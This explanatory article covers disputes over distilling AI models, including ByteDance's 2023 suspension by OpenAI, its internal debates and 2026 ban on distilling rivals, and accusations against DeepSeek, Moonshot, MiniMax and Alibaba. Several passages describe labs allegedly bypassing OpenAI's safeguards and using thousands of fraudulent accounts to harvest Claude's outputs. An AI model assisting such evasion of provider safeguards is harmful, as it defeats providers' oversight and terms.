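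OpenAI could suspend the account without settling these questions, because it did not need a court's permission to stop serving a customer. A suspension ends future access through that account, but it cannot remove what a model has already learned or make the customer delete stored answers. To find other violations, a provider has to examine its customers' prompts, which may contain confidential information, and requests made to collect training data can look much like ordinary ones.

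### Whether the ban is fair

Developers spend heavily on their models, and a competitor that can buy the results for a few hundred dollars' worth of API calls avoids much of that cost. If every rival were allowed to do this, companies would have less reason to pay for the original research and human feedback. This argument is weaker if a rival still has to pay for a strong base model, as the Berkeley experiments suggested in 2023.

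The other argument for the ban is safety. A provider can watch for misuse of its own service and cut off offenders, but it has no such control over a copy. But the Berkeley researchers found that training a model to imitate ChatGPT made its output less toxic. A ban on competitors is also a clumsy way to prevent harm, because it applies equally to careful and reckless rivals. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit those.

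Critics also accuse the AI companies of hypocrisy. Henderson and Lemley write that the companies trained their models on text scraped from others, generally without permission, and now want to stop others from doing the same to them. OpenAI's defenders can reply that ByteDance agreed to the terms, whereas most web authors had no contract with OpenAI. But many websites publish terms against scraping, and an author who was never asked has arguably been treated worse than a company that was paid for access.

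A better reply is that learning from text to build something different is not the same as learning from a product to replace it. American judges drew a similar line in 2025. One held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping pirated copies was not. Another ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used a legal publisher's summaries to build a competing research tool, and Ross appealed. The distinction gives OpenAI only limited help, because the summaries were copyrighted and GPT's answers probably are not, and because many writers say that chatbots compete with them too.

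OpenAI and Microsoft also wrote terms that favoured themselves. OpenAI let customers use its outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's models but not to build independent ones, which encouraged them to stay. Microsoft kept its own ban but required customers with competing services to waive their restrictions on "competitive use" and benchmarking. Meta dropped a similar ban in July 2024. Its licence for Llama 3.1 let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models if they put "Llama" in the new model's name. Meta was giving its models away, so it had less revenue to protect than OpenAI.

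The charge of hypocrisy is convincing against anyone who calls distillation theft, because AI companies reject that word for their own training. But it is a much weaker excuse for ByteDance, which could have declined OpenAI's terms and paid people to write and label its training examples instead.

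## ByteDance's later ban on distillation and the wider dispute, 2024 to 2026

On 22 January 2025, thirteen months after the suspension, ByteDance released Doubao-1.5-pro, a new version of the model behind its chatbot. According to a brief newsletter notice from datayuan, *Doubao large model 1.5Pro is officially released*, ByteDance trained the model without data generated by any other model. The entry in Doubao's own list of results gives the same date but describes only the model's architecture and performance.

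This went further than ByteDance's assurances in December 2023, which concerned only GPT. Taken literally, the claim is also nearly impossible to guarantee, because anyone who collects text from the web now collects chatbots' answers too. It makes more sense as a promise that ByteDance did not deliberately train on other models' outputs. That promise was about to become harder to keep. Two days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

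### Why reasoning traces raised the stakes

In 2023 the Berkeley experiments suggested that imitation passes on a chatbot's style much more easily than its abilities. Reasoning models weakened that conclusion because they write out their steps. A student model trained on those steps, and not just on the answer, learns from hundreds or thousands of tokens that show how to break up a problem, notice a mistake and try another approach.

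OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from customers. In November 2024 Huang, Zou and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, showed in *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2* that customers could still gain a great deal from o1's output. They fine-tuned an open mathematics model with 72 billion parameters on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from o1. It narrowly beat o1-preview, the version OpenAI had released, on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. The contest has few problems, so a narrow win proves little, but even a draw would have been remarkable after such simple training. The model also improved on open-ended questions, although all its training examples were mathematical.

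DeepSeek provided stronger evidence when it released R1. It fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help, and one with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in the same contest. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. That version solved only 47%, so for a model of this size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning.

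These results are consistent with the Berkeley study, which found that a strong base model matters most and that imitating a single skill works well. Step-by-step reasoning is a single skill that helps with many tasks. Huang and colleagues also warned that a student model is limited by its teacher, and that researchers who rely on distillation may never learn to build such a model themselves. ByteDance's managers later made much the same argument.

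### The debates inside Seed

Seed's researchers had at least three major debates about distillation from 2025 on, according to Pekingnology's summary of an August 2026 report by the Chinese outlet Guixinren. The first followed the release of DeepSeek's R1. Some researchers thought Seed had as much talent and computing power as DeepSeek, and wanted to supplement ByteDance's own pre-training by adding answers from leading closed American models to the training data. ByteDance rejected the proposal.

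The second debate came around the end of 2025, as American laboratories installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US export rules kept from Chinese companies. Supporters of distillation now argued that data could make up for missing chips. 胡说成理 (2026) explained the idea in *反蒸馏*, a commentary on the ban: a finished chain of reasoning is the product of computing power that someone else has already used. The proposal won more support this time, but top management still did not approve it.

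In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a much smaller Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which was far better than Seed's language models. K3 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters and run it. Some researchers suggested that Seed compromise by distilling only open-weight models. Seed could run these on its own servers without an account with a rival and, depending on the licence, with little legal risk. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, refused this too.

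The accounts of all three debates come from one outlet's anonymous sources, as 胡说成理 acknowledged. Their outline has some independent support. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*, ByteDance employees told The Information that the argument was old and flared up whenever a strong Chinese open model appeared.

Zhang's own position is better documented, because several newsrooms had their own sources. Two employees told The Information that Zhang, who had rarely spoken at Seed's meetings, addressed the whole team in late July. He said the company should give up some immediate benefits for longer-term aims, which he did not specify. According to 罗 (2026), in *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*, a ByteDance insider told the Beijing News that Zhang had spoken against using other people's outputs to gain a temporary place in the rankings. The business outlet LatePost gave a more technical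 account, in which Zhang argued that distillation mostly copies what Anthropic's model Claude can already do, so a company that relies on it can approach Claude but is unlikely to overtake it (陈 and 高, 2026, *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响*).

The first reports left the scope of the decision unclear. TechNode cautioned in *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) that they did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. According to Guixinren's more specific account, Seed may distil ByteDance's own models into smaller ones but may not use a competitor's model, closed or open, as a teacher. After the meeting, Seed made the ban on distilling competitors' open-weight models an explicit policy and began looking for suspected violations.

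### Whether the ban dates from 2023

Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, treated Zhang's decision as a three-year-old policy. This is only partly right. The April 2023 rule, as ByteDance described it, kept GPT-generated text out of the training data, while the 2026 policy covers every competitor's model, including those that anyone may download. Seed's researchers also debated the matter three times, which suggests that the 2023 rule had not clearly settled it, although they may have been asking for exceptions.

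It is also uncertain whether the 2023 rule came from Zhang. Guixinren's account attributes it to the company and its model team, and the evidence for Zhang's personal involvement comes from later years. The early date does not show that ByteDance already had technical objections to distillation, because OpenAI's terms gave it sufficient reason to ban the practice. Most likely, a rule about complying with one supplier's contract grew into a general research policy, and the part about open-weight models dates from July 2026.

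### TikTok or technical judgement

The Information, citing people close to the company, reported that one reason for the policy was ByteDance's long dispute with the US government over TikTok. Guixinren's sources said the dispute carried "almost zero" weight in the decision. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, rejected the political explanation as guesswork at a company meeting on 6 August, the day after he saw it in the press. He said the company wanted the team to build a sound technical foundation.

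胡说成理 found the ban on open-weight models the best evidence for Liang's version. It argued that ByteDance could distill K3 on its own servers without breaking American companies' terms or leaving traces in their records, so a company worried only about Washington would have no reason to forbid it. The argument is reasonable but overstates how safe K3 was. On 22 July, at about the time of Zhang's speech, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from an Anthropic model. If ByteDance had then trained on K3, it could have been accused of distilling Anthropic's model indirectly.

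On 3 December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, a senior executive who had led the Seed team before its reorganisation in 2025, publicly explained Seed's position on distillation at a ByteDance scholarship event. According to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), Zhu conceded that distillation would be the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, but gave two technical reasons for rejecting it.

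The first is that distillation will become less useful. Zhu expects future models to reason more in internal numerical form and less in readable words, which would leave a student model with less to copy. This forecast is plausible, but a smaller benefit later does not explain why Seed should refuse the benefits now.

Zhu's other reason is stronger. If a team changes its pre-training method, adds a lot of high-quality distilled data during later training, and gets a model that scores well, it cannot easily tell whether the new method helped, because the distilled data may have hidden the method's faults. The team also does not know how the rival produced that data, so it learns little about how to make its own. A laboratory could reduce the problem by running separate experiments without distilled data, but these need computing power that Seed says it lacks.

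The talk also suggested how much work distillation could save. Zhu cited industry estimates that the leading American laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them written by models. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) explained that producing 100 trillion usable tokens may require generating about 1,000 trillion, since most fall below the required standard.

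ByteDance's policy has set it back, or at least the company believes it has. Liang told employees in August that the gap between its language models and the best foreign ones had widened, and Zhu said in December that Seed was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees blamed the refusal to distil, but that explanation is also flattering to a company with more money and staff than the rivals that overtook it. 陈 and 高 described another possible cause, that the big Chinese companies were slow to see how important programming would become.

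The technical and political explanations can both be true. Zhang probably believes that distillation would make Seed a weaker laboratory, since he accepted slower progress to avoid it and several sources describe the same reasoning. The decision was also easier to defend because of TikTok, and because ByteDance bought heavy use of OpenAI's models through Microsoft and could lose that access if it broke the terms again.

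### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check very little of this. ByteDance has not published its training data, and 杨 noted that it is the only major Chinese AI company whose language models are almost all closed. One exception is Seed-OSS, released in August 2025 with two base models, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without. ByteDance offered the second because such data might affect other people's research. 胡说成理 took this as a sign of caution about model-written data. The release also shows that ByteDance uses such data, but not whose model wrote it.

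A model's answer about its own identity is also weak evidence of distillation. In May 2026 developers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, when asked in Chinese, sometimes identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen or as DeepSeek. The usual explanation is that Anthropic had collected Chinese web pages full of those models' answers. A Doubao model that called itself ChatGPT would therefore not prove deliberate distillation.

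The broadest part of Zhang's ban is the hardest to verify because nobody outside ByteDance has usage records for open-weight models running on its servers. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft could search their own records for signs that ByteDance was collecting training data from GPT.

By mid-August 2026 neither Anthropic nor the White House had publicly accused ByteDance, though they had named most of its main Chinese competitors. The Information's November report on OpenAI's complaints to Microsoft also did not identify ByteDance as one of the companies involved. The lack of accusations is only modest indirect evidence in ByteDance's favour, because a company with a large legitimate account has less need of the suspicious accounts that providers look for.

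### The accusations against other laboratories

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek in January 2025, days after R1 appeared, when it told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of distillation. It repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, alleging that DeepSeek had bypassed OpenAI's safeguards to distil GPT models. According to 胡说成理, DeepSeek's only public denial came during the peer review of its R1 paper for *Nature*. DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web data might contain text written by GPT-4. Both statements could be true without ruling out other uses of OpenAI's models, such as annotation.

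Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, so these companies had no right to use it there for any purpose. The volumes differed greatly:

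| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. That is still several times the number of examples that Huang and colleagues needed to match o1-preview in mathematics. In some of its requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria so that the scores could guide another model's training. This is annotation, the use that ByteDance admitted in 2023.

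Anthropic said it had traced each campaign with high confidence from network addresses and other data attached to the requests, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It linked some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and to senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

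In June 2026 Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba's Qwen team had generated 28.8 million exchanges in 44 days through about 25,000 accounts. Alibaba replied through the press that it does not train its models on the outputs of proprietary models. Pekingnology also lists Z.ai, another Chinese developer, among the companies Anthropic has named. As of 17 August, 胡说成理 had found no official reply from the other accused companies.

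In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building K3 through large-scale covert distillation of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Hours later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of financial sanctions and of adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. As of August, the US government had done neither.

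The release dates cast doubt on Kratsios's accusation. 胡说成理 wrote that Fable 5 was released to the public on 1 July and K3 on 16 July, and cited two American researchers who thought this made the claim technically implausible. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, dates the launch to 9 June, which would leave five weeks. Neither period is long enough to build a model of K3's size from scratch, though either could be long enough to fine-tune an almost finished one on Fable 5's answers. In that case, most of K3's ability would have come from Moonshot's own work.

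### How the cases compare

| Case | Scale | Access | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2023 | Unknown; OpenAI called direct use "minimal" | Paying customer of OpenAI and Microsoft | Leaked documents, partial admission | OpenAI suspended its account; Microsoft kept it as a customer |
| DeepSeek, accused by OpenAI | No total made public | Safeguards allegedly bypassed | OpenAI's own findings | Memorandum to Congress |
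| Three laboratories, February 2026 | Over 16 million exchanges | Accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent | Anthropic's records | Stronger detection, warnings shared with other companies and authorities |
| Alibaba, June 2026 | 28.8 million exchanges | Accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent | Anthropic's account to the Senate | Letter to a Senate committee |
| Moonshot's K3, July 2026 | No total made public | Described only as covert | White House statement | Threats of sanctions |

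Unlike the companies accused later, ByteDance had permission to use the models, and the dispute was about what it did with the answers. Suspending its account was therefore a simple and meaningful penalty, at least for its direct access. A suspension would achieve much less against a company that was never an approved customer, which is one reason Anthropic turned to other laboratories, cloud providers and the government for help. Anthropic also said it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers.

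The leak from ByteDance revealed what employees intended and how they discussed it, but gave no reliable measure of how much GPT text they used. A provider's records contain the number and content of the requests, but don't show what the developer did with the answers. Sixteen million exchanges could produce sixteen million training examples, or far fewer if the developer discarded most of them or used some for testing. Only a company's internal documents or training data could show how many were used for training, and ByteDance is the only accused company whose internal documents a journalist is known to have described in detail.

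The totals are also small compared with the several trillion tokens of distilled data that Zhu spoke of adding. Even if each of the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba had produced 10,000 tokens, a generous estimate, the total would be less than 0.3 trillion. A company that wanted trillions of tokens could obtain them much more easily by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Seed's researchers proposed this option in July 2026, and no American provider could have detected it or cut it off.
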